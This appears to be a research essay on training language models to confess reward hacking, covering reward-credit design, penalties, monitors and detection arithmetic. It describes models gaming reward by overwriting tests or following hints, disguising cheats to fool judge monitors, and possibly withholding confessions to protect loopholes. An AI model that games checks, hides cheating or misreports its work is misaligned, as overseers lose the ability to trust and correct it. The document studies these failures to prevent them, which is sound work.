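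| Reward credited to the answer | Honest attempt | Cheat | Cheating leads by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only (separate credit) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Task and confession rewards (summed credit) | 0.80 | 1.45 | 0.65 |

Summing the rewards gives cheating a bonus of 0.25. The bonus comes entirely from the gap between the two confession rewards, so it would vanish if honest attempts and cheats were equally easy to report. It would also be larger for flagrant cheats than for subtle ones. If a subtle cheat earned only 0.40 for its confession, its lead over honesty would shrink to 0.10.

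Perfect reward separation removes the subsidy but leaves cheating with its original lead of 0.40, so a model trained this way would still learn to cheat on this task.

The subsidy does the most harm on easier tasks, where honesty would otherwise earn more than cheating. If an honest attempt passed 60 percent of the time and the other numbers stayed the same, cheating would earn 0.10 less than honesty on average with separate credit, but 0.15 more with summed credit. On the hard task, cheating earns more either way, and the subsidy mainly makes the model learn it sooner. In the simplest model of training, with only two options, the number of steps needed to reach a given rate of cheating is inversely proportional to the difference in average reward, so summed credit would get there in about three-fifths as many steps.

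A developer could sum the rewards by accident, because common training methods do it by default. In one of them, GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times. The method compares each attempt's total score with the group's average and uses the difference to make every word of that attempt more or less likely. If the total includes the confession score, a good confession also makes the cheating before it more likely. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes the same problem in models that write database queries. A query that reads a nonexistent table can still earn other rewards, such as credit for correct formatting, that outweigh the penalty for the error.

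Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SLCA-GRPO*, measured the harm from summing credit. They trained agents that look up information with software tools and then write a summary for the user. In one example, a customer asks where an order is, and the agent retrieves the order's history instead of its status. The history happens to contain the answer, so the summary is correct. If credit is summed, the agent can be rewarded for the wrong lookup because the summary was good.

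The researchers trained the same models on the same data with the same rewards, either summing the two scores or crediting each to its own part of the output. With a 7-billion-parameter model, separate credit raised the average success rate over three training runs per method from 76.6 to 79.1 percent on tasks like those in training, and from 31.9 to 41.0 percent on longer customer-service conversations. In the plotted runs, agents trained with summed scores also ended up making slightly more lookups without succeeding more often, perhaps because the extra lookups helped them earn the summary reward.

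This is good evidence that credit for a report can distort the behavior that comes before it, but the distortions were poor lookups rather than deliberate cheating. The two methods also scaled the scores differently, so separation may not explain all of the improvement.

The nearest human parallel is a bounty that offenders can collect on their own offence. In an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, rewards like this led players to form cartels just to betray each other. OpenAI's reward separation is meant to prevent the equivalent in confession training.

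### One network for the answer and the confession

Even with reward separation, the same network produces both the confession and the behavior it reports. Zhan and colleagues guarantee only that, within each training update, the summary's score doesn't affect the part of the adjustment that comes from the lookups. The part that comes from the summary still changes the network that will choose the next lookup.

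Whether such an adjustment makes cheating more likely depends on how the two behaviors overlap inside the model. Let g₁ be the direction in which training moves the model's internal numbers to make an honest confession more likely, and g₂ the direction that would make a cheating answer more likely. A small step of size ε along g₁ changes the logarithm of the probability of cheating by roughly

ε(g₁ · g₂).

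If the two directions partly agree, the product is positive and practice at confessing increases cheating. The product is negative if they partly conflict and zero if they are at right angles. In Zhan and colleagues' agents, the directions for lookups and summaries were nearly at right angles, so training one had little immediate effect on the other. Nobody has published this measurement for cheating and confession, and the effect of even a small overlap could add up over thousands of training steps.

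Confession training could plausibly reduce misconduct or increase it. To write a good confession, a model has to list the instructions that its answer should have followed, and practicing this might help it track those instructions while answering. But it also practices describing tricks that fooled a grader, which might make it more likely to use them.

Effects of this kind can spread from one part of a model's output to another. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewarding only a model's final output could still teach it to write reasoning that hides bad behavior. One explanation is that learning to write safe-looking answers also leads the model to write safe-looking reasoning.

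Good conduct may carry over less readily. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on programming tasks with exploitable graders. Its rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent. Versions of the model that had already learned to follow a written set of values also learned to cheat when given the same training. Using about a quarter of each training step for questions about those values, with a separate judge grading the answers, did not reduce the cheating.

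OpenAI reportedly gave a similar share of its training to confessions. The experiment suggests that training a model in good conduct with a separate reward may do little to stop cheating that a grader rewards. It is weaker evidence about confessions, because a confession is about the answer the model has just given, and a question about values may not be. The values training also lowered the share of cheats that each of the researchers' three monitors caught on one of the benchmarks, apparently because the models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

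The closest existing case of a model that learns to misbehave and admit it comes from Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored it. They first fine-tuned the model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a hint had influenced it, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for giving the wrong answers the hints suggested. They also ran the reinforcement learning on a model that had skipped the fine-tuning and on one trained to ignore hints. The table shows the results after reinforcement learning, for kinds of hint that did not appear in the fine-tuning.

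| Training before reinforcement learning | Followed the hint | Admitted it, when it did | Followed it without admitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to admit using hints | Over 99% | 94% | 6% |
| None | Over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Learned to ignore hints | Over 99% | 1% | 99% |

The first model's admission rate rose from 43 to 94 percent during the last stage, even though the reward in that stage gave no credit for admissions. Turpin and colleagues suggest that because the model already tended to mention hints, it could most easily learn to exploit them by reasoning about them openly, so it learned to exploit hints and to admit it at the same time.

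The experiment provides little evidence about whether admission training increases cheating, because all three models cheated almost every time. A second version, in which the researchers left three kinds of hint out of the reinforcement learning, allows a better comparison. The model trained to admit using hints followed the omitted hints 72 percent of the time, compared with 68 and 69 percent for the other two. Chance differences between training runs could easily produce a gap that small. The fine-tuning had also slightly increased hint-following before any reinforcement learning, but the model could have been imitating the fine-tuning examples, many of which showed a model following hints.

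Turpin and colleagues expect more trouble with complicated exploits, which a model has to think through before it can use them. A model that has learned to discuss exploits in its reasoning may discover some it would otherwise have missed. A confession comes after the answer, so it can't help the model find the exploit it has just used. Confessing could still help the model find exploits on later tasks if what it practices in its confessions carries over to its reasoning.

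Leonard and Zeckhauser worry that an official pardon weakens guilt. This is a close human parallel, because taxpayers' behavior would change without any new incentive to evade.

### A confession that stays in memory

A confession could also affect a model's conduct without further training. An agent working through a series of tasks may keep a record of earlier ones, either in the same conversation or in notes to itself. If the record includes a cheat and a confession, the agent will see both when it next has a chance to cheat.

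Psychologists have found that people's past conduct can influence their later choices. Drawing on reviews by Mullen and Monin (2016) and Ferguson and colleagues (2024), La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) write in *Echoes of Deeds* that people sometimes act consistently with an earlier good deed and sometimes treat it as permission to be selfish. The second pattern is called moral licensing. People may also try to make up for something they did wrong.

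A confession is hard to place in this scheme because it is a good act that reports a bad one. A model that stays consistent with its past behavior might repeat either the cheating or the honesty. If it treats an honest confession as a license to misbehave, it will cheat more, and if it tries to make amends, it will cheat less.

La Cava and Tagarelli tested whether an irrelevant moral history changes the choices of eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A typical prompt tells the model that it is Alex and mentions something Alex did last week. A utility company has accidentally credited Alex with €30, and the model must choose whether to return all of it, half or nothing. They measured how likely the model was to choose the most ethical option after a good, neutral or bad history. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with a neutral history. Asterisks mark statistically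 significant changes.

| Model | Good history | Bad history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7* | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1* | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3* | −1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2* | −2.2 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8* | +0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 |

A good history improved later choices in every model, though the effect was clear in only five. This is consistency rather than licensing, which would have produced negative numbers in the first column. Bad histories had smaller effects, none statistically significant on this measure. Putting three bad deeds in the prompt also usually made little difference, although it seemed to cause some compensation in two models.

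The models may not have been tracking anyone's moral standing. In three of them, choices also improved when someone other than Alex did the good deed. In three, pleasant events with no moral content had a similar effect. Some of the result may come from models continuing a prompt about decent behavior with more decent behavior.

These were also narrated histories of a fictional person, and none contained a confession. The results are weak evidence against the idea that a good deed on record gives a model license to misbehave. We can infer less from them about an agent that reads a record of its own cheating and subsequent confession.

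A longer record of confessions might matter more. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) examines prolonged exposure to negative stories, and La Cava and Tagarelli summarize its finding as a decline in models' moral reasoning. An agent that stored hundreds of its own confessions would have many descriptions of misconduct to read, no matter how honest they were.

The best evidence on records of a model's own conduct comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026). Models played ten rounds of the word-guessing game Wordle with full memory of earlier rounds. The solution was in a hidden file, and opening it counted as cheating. Three models cheated at least sometimes, often after several honest rounds. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

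The researchers call this behavior addictive, but a simpler explanation is that the model now knew where to find the answer. They also didn't ask the model to confess. A follow-up could insert a confession after the first cheat in some games and a neutral note in others, with both mentioning the file. Any difference in later cheating would then come from the confession and not from knowing about the file.

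### Cheating with the confession in mind

A model with information about the forgiveness policy could use it when deciding whether to misbehave, as some taxpayers do when they withhold payment in expectation of an amnesty. To do this, the model must predict that it will be able to confess, connect that prediction to its current choice, and be influenced by the consequences that the policy removes. The first two conditions are realistic because today's models can reason about how people will evaluate them. It is less clear that any model meets the third.

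Roth and colleagues told five models that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or that their existence depended on winning. Neither message changed the rate of cheating much, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated somewhat less when the stakes were higher. Instructions that forbade cheating reduced it in all five models, though not to zero. A model that decided whether to cheat by weighing incentives should have responded more to the stakes. This evidence is indirect, however, because the experiment did not vary the penalty for cheating, which is what forgiveness would change.

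A model that plans ahead could also have a reason not to confess. Turpin and colleagues suggest using admissions to find and repair flaws in the reward. A commenter on the January post by Barak and colleagues similarly proposed treating confessions as bug reports about the training tasks. A model that admits a cheat could therefore lose all the future rewards it would have earned by repeating it.

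Suppose the judge accepts an honest admission 95 percent of the time and a false denial 50 percent of the time. Admitting the cheat then earns the model 0.45 more reward on average than denying it. But suppose also that the admission has a 10 percent chance of leading developers to close the loophole, and that the model gains 0.40 each time it uses the loophole. If the model would otherwise use the loophole n more times, admitting the cheat reduces its future reward by 0.04n on average. Hiding the cheat therefore earns more reward overall if n is 12 or more.

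A tax evader who explains a clever scheme to the tax office faces the same problem, because the office can then look for it elsewhere and the evader can't safely use it again. Pilots, by contrast, had good reason to report hazards. When their safety reports got a slick runway resurfaced, the repair made their own flights safer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would not teach a model to protect a loophole in this way. It scores each confession separately, so the rewards a model loses after the loophole is fixed don't lower the score of the confession that led to the fix. The model would already have to care about later tasks. Barak and colleagues accept that a model with long-term goals might try to shape its confessions if it knew they were monitored. The commenters who discussed this possibility gave arguments but no examples of a model doing it.

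Developers could also mistake the effect of their own repairs for concealment. Suppose training tasks contain 100 loopholes and the model confesses to using 90 of them. If the developers repair those 90, the confession rate on the other 10 will be zero, although the model's honesty hasn't changed. Repeated repairs leave behind the loopholes that the model doesn't confess to using, whether it overlooks them or hides them.

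### Developers who leave the loophole open

If confessions report nearly every cheat, developers may also feel less urgency about fixing the grader. The model would then keep getting the 0.40 advantage from the first example in every round of training, even though confessing adds nothing to its reward.

There is no direct evidence that confessions have made any developer complacent, but some researchers present admission as an alternative to prevention. In an article for the AI data company Scale AI, Siegel and Turpin describe training a model to admit reward hacking, instead of stopping it, as a promising direction. They argue that on hard problems it is extremely difficult to build a grader that a model can't exploit, so some cheating will happen anyway, and it is better to know about it.

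Measures that count only unadmitted cheating, like OpenAI's 4.4 percent figure, could make developers complacent. Turpin and colleagues used a similar measure in the experiment with misleading hints. For the model that had learned to admit using hints, it was 6 percent both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. A developer who watched only this measure would have missed that the model went from following roughly a tenth of the hints to following nearly all of them between those two points.

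Besides wasting training, leaving a loophole open could make further misconduct more likely. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* argues that training that produces reward hacking is also more likely to produce "training-gaming", in which a model deliberately does whatever scores well in training, possibly to gain power later. If so, tolerating faulty graders would make a model more likely to plan around the forgiveness policy. If a developer also used transcripts of cheats and confessions as training examples for the next model, that model might learn to cheat by imitation. *Countdown-Code* found that models can pick up reward hacking from training examples even when as few as 1 percent of them show it.

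American states promised stricter enforcement with their tax amnesties, then let it fade. An amnesty brings in money quickly, while better auditing is slow and unpopular. Confession reports could similarly lead developers to tolerate a weak grader, or they could show developers exactly which graders to repair. The outcome depends on what developers do with the reports, which no training experiment can settle.

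### The missing experiment

A training experiment could show whether confession training makes models cheat more. It would need at least three versions of the training that differ only in the confessions. In the first, the model does the tasks and never confesses. In the second, it also confesses, and the confession reward applies only to the confession. In the third, it also confesses, but the training adds the confession reward to the task reward.

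If the model cheats more with summed credit than with separate credit, the confession reward is reinforcing cheating. If it cheats more with separate credit than with no confessions, the likely cause is the shared network. To strengthen the second comparison, a fourth version could have the model summarize each answer and earn a separate reward for the summary's accuracy. This would show whether any change came from confessing or just from extra training.

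Many models don't cheat enough for the comparison to work. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI describes failing to get mid-sized Qwen3 models to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen3 model took shortcuts in only 0.9 percent of 4,000 runs under neutral instructions, so they wrote prompts that encouraged shortcuts. A model that already cheats 99 percent of the time is also a poor choice, because it can hardly cheat more. Researchers would need to choose tasks on which the model without confessions cheats some of the time. One way to adjust how often it cheats is to change the difficulty, since Roth and colleagues found that most models cheat more as games get harder.

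Much of the equipment already exists. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* comes with an open programming environment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to overwrite the tests that grade it. *Steering RL Training* compares models trained with a loophole to a model trained without one, a baseline that would be useful here too. The project's funding page, Manifund's *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, lists a modest $7,909 for computing and access to the model that served as a monitor. An outside user reports there that the code replicates.

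The researchers shouldn't use the confessions to count the cheating, because confession training changes how often the model confesses. Hidden tests would catch programs that pass the visible tests without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* has an even cleaner setup, in which a model can solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that checks it. Answers are easy to verify, so the researchers know exactly how often the model cheated.

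They should also count cheats that fail. With summed credit, a model whose cheat fails the tests can still earn 0.95 for describing the attempt, so failed attempts could become more common too. Failed attempts are easy to miss. Jiang and colleagues at first had a judge examine only runs that passed the visible tests or changed them. When they reviewed the types of failed attempt this had missed, they found another 8,413 runs with shortcuts.

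The researchers would also need to measure cheating throughout training, because a subsidy may make it rise sooner without changing its final level. They could repair the loopholes that the confessions reveal and then train the model again, over several rounds. Repairs remove the loopholes the model readily confesses to, so its confession rate could fall even if it hasn't started hiding cheats. To rule out this explanation, the researchers could plant new loopholes of the same kinds in each round and check whether the model confesses less often to using them.

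Finally, the experiment needs enough training runs, with different random seeds, to tell a real effect from chance. As a rule of thumb, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d between two versions takes about

16(s/d)²

runs of each, where s is the typical spread between identical runs. If s is 10 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 64 runs per version. Three runs per version, the number that Zhan and colleagues used, would reliably reveal only a difference of 23 points or more.

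Memory and planning are easier to study because researchers can test them on finished models. To test memory, they could keep an agent's confession in its record for the next task in some runs and delete it in others. To test planning, they could tell some models before a task that they will be able to confess without penalty, tell others that they will lose their score if they admit cheating, and tell the rest nothing. If the models promised forgiveness cheat more than those told nothing, they are responding to the policy much as the shopkeeper responds to an expected amnesty.

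## Design features that would keep forgiveness from rewarding misconduct

On the hard programming task in the example from Barak and colleagues, cheating gets an average reward of 0.50 and honest work gets 0.10. A badly designed confession scheme widens this 0.40 gap, and even a well-designed one only leaves it unchanged. Developers therefore have to keep confession from adding to the reward for cheating and also remove the advantage cheating already has.

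| Design feature | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Reward separation | The confession reward reinforcing the cheat that came before it |
| Equal pay for accurate reports | An admission earning more than an honest "nothing to report" |
| Penalties for omissions | Admitting small faults and leaving out a large one |
| No forgiveness for deliberate or repeated acts | Planning the cheat and the confession together |
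| Repairing the loophole | The same cheat paying again later in training |
| Penalties for cheats found independently | Cheating earning more than honest work |
| Counting cheats in runs without a confession | A rise in cheating that good confession rates conceal |

### Paying for the report and not for the cheat

Reward separation is the easiest of these features to add. Adding confession credit to the task reward would increase cheating's lead by 0.25. Keeping the two separate prevents that increase but leaves the original lead of 0.40.

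Rewarding every accurate report equally is a second safeguard in case separation fails. It doesn't by itself remove the extra 0.25, because an honest model still gets less reward when it isn't sure whether its program works. The developer could instead ask about conduct, such as whether the model changed the tests or wrote known answers into its program. An honest model can answer that as confidently as a cheat can, but the developer then learns less about innocent mistakes.

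Rewarding admissions more than reports of no misconduct would also invite false admissions. Suppose an accepted admission earned a reward of 1.2 and an accepted "nothing to report" earned 1. If the judge accepted 70 percent of a model's honest "nothing to report" answers, the model would earn more on average by inventing a fault whenever the judge accepted more than 58 percent of invented faults. The difficulty with equal rewards is that "nothing to report" is much harder to check than an admission.

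A penalty for omissions is meant to stop partial confessions. It lowers the reward for confessing, so it doesn't reduce what the model gains from cheating. Barak and colleagues argue that the penalty can work even when the right answer is unclear. A model may not know whether a safety policy requires it to refuse a borderline request, but it can always mention that it had to make that decision.

The penalty works only if someone notices the omission. A commenter on their post suggested planting subtle opportunities to cheat, so that the judge knows in advance what an honest confession should contain. Another replied that a capable model might recognize the planted cases and confess honestly only in those. A heavy penalty also gives the model a reason to list every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones hard to find.

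### Deliberate and repeated cheating

The FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations and is hard to use twice in five years. No published confession experiment seems to have tested either rule on an AI model, and both are hard to apply to one.

If forgiveness covers only mistakes, a model gains by describing a cheat as a mistake. The two can be hard to tell apart, as in the letter with alternating sentence lengths. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were difficult and that it would approximate, then labeled the sentences as if the counts were right. According to OpenAI's paraphrase, the model's confession mentioned the labels but described a failed attempt. A judge would have to decide whether the letter was a deception or a poor effort, and confessions are currently weak evidence of motive.

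A limit on repeated offences makes sense for pilots, whose individual records can be checked. A model in training attempts thousands of tasks, so almost every cheat is a repeat, and withdrawing forgiveness after the first few would soon amount to having none. Putting the limit on the task may be more practical. For example, after a certain number of confessions to the same trick, the developer could be required to fix the task or drop it from training.

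### Repairing the loophole

Suppose a developer makes the test files read-only and adds tests that the model never sees. If this cuts the cheat's chance of success from 50 to 5 percent, the expected reward for cheating is 0.05, which is lower than the reward for honest work even without a penalty.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) explains why removing the reward for cheating is safer than punishing it. The paper uses a mathematical model that treats training as selection among behaviors and compares several responses to cheating. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that a monitor is less likely to detect, or report that the task can't be solved. A penalty for detected cheating leaves undetected cheating rewarded, so training can favor better hiding. Once a repair removes the reward for all cheating, the agent gains nothing by hiding it.

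But developers can't repair loopholes that monitors miss and models don't report.

Developers can also narrow the gap between the rewards for cheating and for honest work by making honest work succeed more often. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that tested its code. On hard problems, which the model could initially solve 20 percent of the time, it learned to cheat in every training run without a monitor. On easier problems, where its initial success rate was 49 percent, it did so in 60 percent of runs. However, a developer who needs a model to learn hard tasks can't always substitute easy ones.

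### What a confessed cheat should cost

While a loophole is open, a penalty can make cheating earn less than honest work. Suppose inspectors find half of all unconfessed cheats and the training subtracts 1 for each one they find. Cheating without confessing then earns an average of 0.50 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, compared with 0.10 for honest work.

Now suppose a model that confesses avoids inspection. If confessing carries no penalty, cheating and confessing earns the full 0.50, and the penalty for getting caught no longer deters cheating. Deducting reward for confessed cheating can restore deterrence. The table shows what each choice earns, excluding the reward for the confession itself.

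| Charge | Honest work | Cheat and confess | Cheat in silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

If the charge for confessed cheating is 0.45, a model earns the most by working honestly, and one that has cheated still does better to confess. The charge must exceed 0.40, or cheating and confessing would earn at least as much as honest work. It must also stay below 0.50, the expected penalty for silence, or a model that had cheated would have no reason to confess. This is Kaplow and Shavell's rule for setting the charge, with a lower limit added.

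Confession can't replace detection, because both conditions can hold only if the expected penalty for silence is above 0.40. If inspectors find only 30 percent of cheats, silent cheating earns 0.20, which beats honest work whatever the charge for confessing. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to rise above 1.33 before any charge could work.

Confessions can still reduce the number of inspections needed. If a thorough inspection always finds a cheat, checking half of the unconfessed runs gives a detection probability of 0.5. Among 1,000 runs that include 400 confessed cheats, this takes 300 inspections instead of 500. The saving shrinks as cheating becomes rarer, because inspectors still have to check runs without a confession.

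### False alarms and hidden cheats

Real inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag a share f of honest runs, find a share d of silent cheats and impose a penalty P, the charge a must satisfy

0.40 + fP < a < dP.

With the numbers above and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the charge must be between 0.45 and 0.50. If the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, no charge works, because honest work earns nothing on average.

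The model might also disguise its cheating. Suppose that a disguise lowers the reward by 0.05 and cuts the chance of detection from 50 to 20 percent. With a penalty of 1, disguised cheating earns 0.50 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.25, more than honest work. The penalty makes open cheating unprofitable, but hidden cheating replaces it. In Hochberg's model, hiding beats open cheating whenever it reduces the expected penalty by more than it reduces the gain from cheating.

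A larger penalty could make disguised cheating unprofitable too. Without false alarms, the penalty would have to exceed 1.75. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it would have to exceed 2.33. Honest work would then earn slightly less than zero, so a model might do better by submitting nothing.

The danger is greatest on tasks the model doubts it can solve. On an easier task where honest attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, honest work yields much more than the 0.25 from disguised cheating. Hochberg likewise concludes, more generally, that a penalty can restore honest effort on tasks an agent is confident about while leading it to hide its cheating on the others.

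### Penalties in actual training

Jiang and colleagues built HackTrace, a monitor that scores a model's internal activity from 0 to 1 for signs of a shortcut as the model writes code. They trained Qwen3-8B on prompts that allowed shortcuts. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus the monitor's score times a penalty weight.

Without a penalty, 82–91 percent of the solutions that passed were cheats, depending on the training setup. With penalty weights of 2 and 10, that share fell to 1–5 percent. Honest solutions that passed rose from 5–8 percent of attempts to 27–32 percent, so the model hadn't stopped solving problems.

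Smaller penalties were much less effective. The table's results come from a setup in which some training problems had wrong tests that could be passed only by cheating. Both rates were measured on separate problems with correct tests.

| Penalty weight | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

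At a weight of 0.5, a successful cheat still earned about 0.56 after the penalty, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. The monitor detected most of the cheats, but the penalty was too small to remove the advantage of cheating. A charge below 0.40 fails for the same reason in the pricing example.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a penalty based on a "self-report probe". After the model finishes, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", then read the model's internal activity at that point. Because the researchers supply the answer, this isn't a confession, despite the probe's name.

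With a weight of 10, this penalty also nearly eliminated cheating, but it increasingly penalized honest work. Late in the initial training, it subtracted an average of 1.99 from the reward for honest solutions that passed, although passing added only 1. HackTrace subtracted 0.05. As training continued under the self-report penalty, the share of attempts with no code rose from 41 to 90 percent because the model had learned to avoid the penalty by submitting nothing.

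This collapse seems to have come from how the researchers first trained the probe. A version trained on more complete labels, which included many failed attempts at cheating, didn't cause it. Late in the extended training, 26 percent of attempts under that version were honest passes, compared with 20 percent under a HackTrace monitor trained on the same labels. The experiment is therefore a reason to worry about errors in a monitor, but it doesn't show that self-reports are useless.

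Wong and colleagues had less success with penalties. They repeated each experiment ten times without prompting the model to cheat. When they penalized cheats flagged by a probe of the model's internal activity or by a larger language model acting as judge, most runs still ended in cheating. The model learned to make its cheats look innocent to the judge. It added explanations after the code in 5 percent of cheats without a monitor and 29 percent with the judge, and some cheats printed "All tests passed!"

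Artificial monitors that made random errors did as well or better, even when they were less accurate to begin with. A model can learn to exploit a judge that is easily impressed by explanations, but it can't learn to exploit coin flips. For a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time, Wong and colleagues calculate an average reward of 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for trying honestly. The first figure follows if a successful cheat earns 3.5 and loses 3 when caught:

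0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

The figure for honesty assumes that about 35 percent of attempts succeed and accounts for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, honesty earns more reward only when the monitor is right more than about 83 percent of the time.

Weak penalties didn't stop the cheating. Stronger ones suppressed it more, but in training with probes, stronger penalties also came with larger changes in the model's internal activity that made cheats harder to detect. In the harshest setup, 40 percent of runs degenerated into producing only wrong answers.

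The two studies' results probably differ because the researchers trained their monitors differently. Jiang and colleagues used more than 130,000 examples from the same model and kind of task, while Wong and colleagues trained most of their probes on other material. When they trained a probe on cheats from their own environment, it suppressed cheating much better. But developers can collect such examples only for cheats they already know about, and one version of HackTrace did far worse in an unfamiliar environment.

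Wong and colleagues improved their results in two other settings by flagging more cases, using easier tasks and choosing a more capable judge. In one, where the model padded biographies with invented facts, these changes brought the cheating rate 86 percentage points below the rate with no monitor. They still conclude that monitoring cannot replace a well-designed task.

Some evidence also suggests that stronger penalties do not mainly teach concealment. Hochberg reanalyzed 266 published training runs in which models lost reward when a probe detected signs of deception. One sign of cheating was a gap of more than 30 percentage points between the pass rates on the visible test and on all the tests. Such gaps appeared in 72 percent of runs without a penalty, and in 53, 34 and 14 percent of runs with penalties of 1, 3 and 10. Many of the models had evidently stopped cheating, since a cheat that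 only fooled the probe would still have failed the extra tests.

### Should a confession cost anything?

None of these penalty experiments asked the model to confess. Combining penalties with confessions raises a dispute that is harder to settle than the pricing example makes it seem.

The argument against any penalty for confessed misconduct is that it would give the model an incentive to hide what it did. A penalty would also break OpenAI's promise that nothing in a confession counts against the model.

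Penalizing cheating can remove admissions while leaving much of the cheating in place, as happened in Jiang and colleagues' study. In their original data, 93 percent of cheating solutions to problems with read-only tests named the shortcut in a code comment, in effect a voluntary admission. They then trained models with a penalty from a simple detector that looked at the words in the code. Later in training, 46 percent of passing solutions were cheats again, now mostly without comments, and the detector missed 339 out of 344.

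Reward separation wouldn't fully solve this. Trainers could subtract the penalty for confessed cheating from the answer's score and leave the confession's score alone, so that nothing directly trained the model to deny cheating. But cheats the model admitted would still score lower than cheats it didn't admit, so training could favor cheats that the model is less likely to recognize or report. Dropping confessed cheats from training has a similar flaw, because only unconfessed cheats would still earn reward.

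Supporters of a charge argue that free confession lets the model keep everything it gained by cheating. A developer could have a written admission that the model cheated on an answer and still train it to produce more answers like that one. Supporters can also reply that a charge doesn't have to make hiding worthwhile. A charge of 0.45 gives the model a reason to hide, but the expected penalty of 0.50 for hiding gives it a stronger reason to confess.

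That reply depends on knowing the expected penalty for silence, which developers can't easily measure because they don't see the cheats that inspectors miss. Suppose they believe that inspectors find half of all cheats, but the true figure is 30 percent. A penalty of 0.45 for confessed cheating would be too high. Silent cheating would earn 0.20, honest work 0.10 and confessed cheating 0.05, so the model would learn to cheat and deny it. With no penalty for confessed cheating, cheating would still earn more than honest work, but the developer would at least hear about it.

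### Penalizing only what inspectors find

A compromise is to penalize a cheat only if inspectors find it without using the confession, and to do so even if the model confesses. With a detection probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, cheating earns 0 on average whether or not the model confesses, and honest work earns 0.10. Lying in the confession doesn't help the model avoid the penalty, and the confession reward gives it a reason to tell the truth.

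This avoids having to set the right charge, but the developer can't save on inspections, since confessed runs need checking as often as the rest. The inspectors also mustn't see the confessions. If reading a confession raised their chance of finding the cheat from 50 to 90 percent, the expected penalty would rise from 0.50 to 0.90, so confessing would in effect carry a penalty of 0.40. A similar barrier in aviation separates NASA, which collects the reports, from the FAA.

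The compromise still rewards cheating where detection is weak. If inspectors find only 20 percent of cheats, cheating earns 0.30, and the model will tend to cheat and confess. Developers have to handle those cases by repairing the tasks, and they can use confessions to choose which tasks to repair without changing the score of the run that revealed the problem.

Confessions could also help measure how much cheating the inspectors catch. If a model admits to 200 cheats and the inspectors had independently found 60 of them, their detection rate for those cheats is 30 percent. The rate for cheats the model doesn't admit could well be lower, but this estimate is better than none.

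The compromise still leaves the model under pressure to hide cheating from the inspectors, and a model that learns to hide it in its answers could start hiding it in its confessions too. OpenAI is more cautious about this risk with some of its monitors. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several layers of monitoring, including probes of internal activity, investigating agents and human responders. According to Hochberg, OpenAI keeps runs flagged by its misalignment monitors in training with their rewards unchanged, because penalizing them could select for hidden misconduct.

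On current evidence, the compromise looks better than either penalizing confessions or relying on them alone, provided that inspectors are accurate and developers fix what the inspectors miss. It keeps the promise that made confessions honest in OpenAI's experiments and uses the kind of penalty that worked for HackTrace. No published experiment appears to have tested that promise and penalty together.

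The order in which rewards and penalties are introduced may matter. Hochberg simulated training with a penalty for detected cheating and a reward for reporting that a task was unsolvable. When both started at the same time, reports had not replaced hidden cheating by the end of about half of the runs with one common training method and all of the runs with another. Rewarding reports from the beginning of training prevented this in nearly all cases. These reports were made instead of cheating, while confessions come after it, so the result may not carry over to confessions. It is still a reason to establish honest reporting before adding penalties.

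### Counting cheats when nobody asks for a confession

A high confession rate can hide a rise in cheating. To check for this, developers could set aside some runs in which they never request a confession and compare the rate of cheating in those runs with the rate before confession training.

Someone still has to find the cheats in those runs. A monitor that developers have used for penalties is a poor choice, because the model may have learned to evade it. Hochberg proposes comparing it with another monitor that the developers never use in training or in choosing between versions of the model. If κ is the share of runs with hidden cheating, the difference between the shares of runs the two monitors flag is

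(d′ − d)κ,

where d is the training monitor's chance of catching a hidden cheat and d′ is the other monitor's. Suppose that 10 percent of runs contain hidden cheats, and that the training monitor catches 20 percent of them and the other monitor 60 percent. In 1,000 runs, they will flag 20 and 60 cheats. If cheating has really stopped, both should flag almost none.

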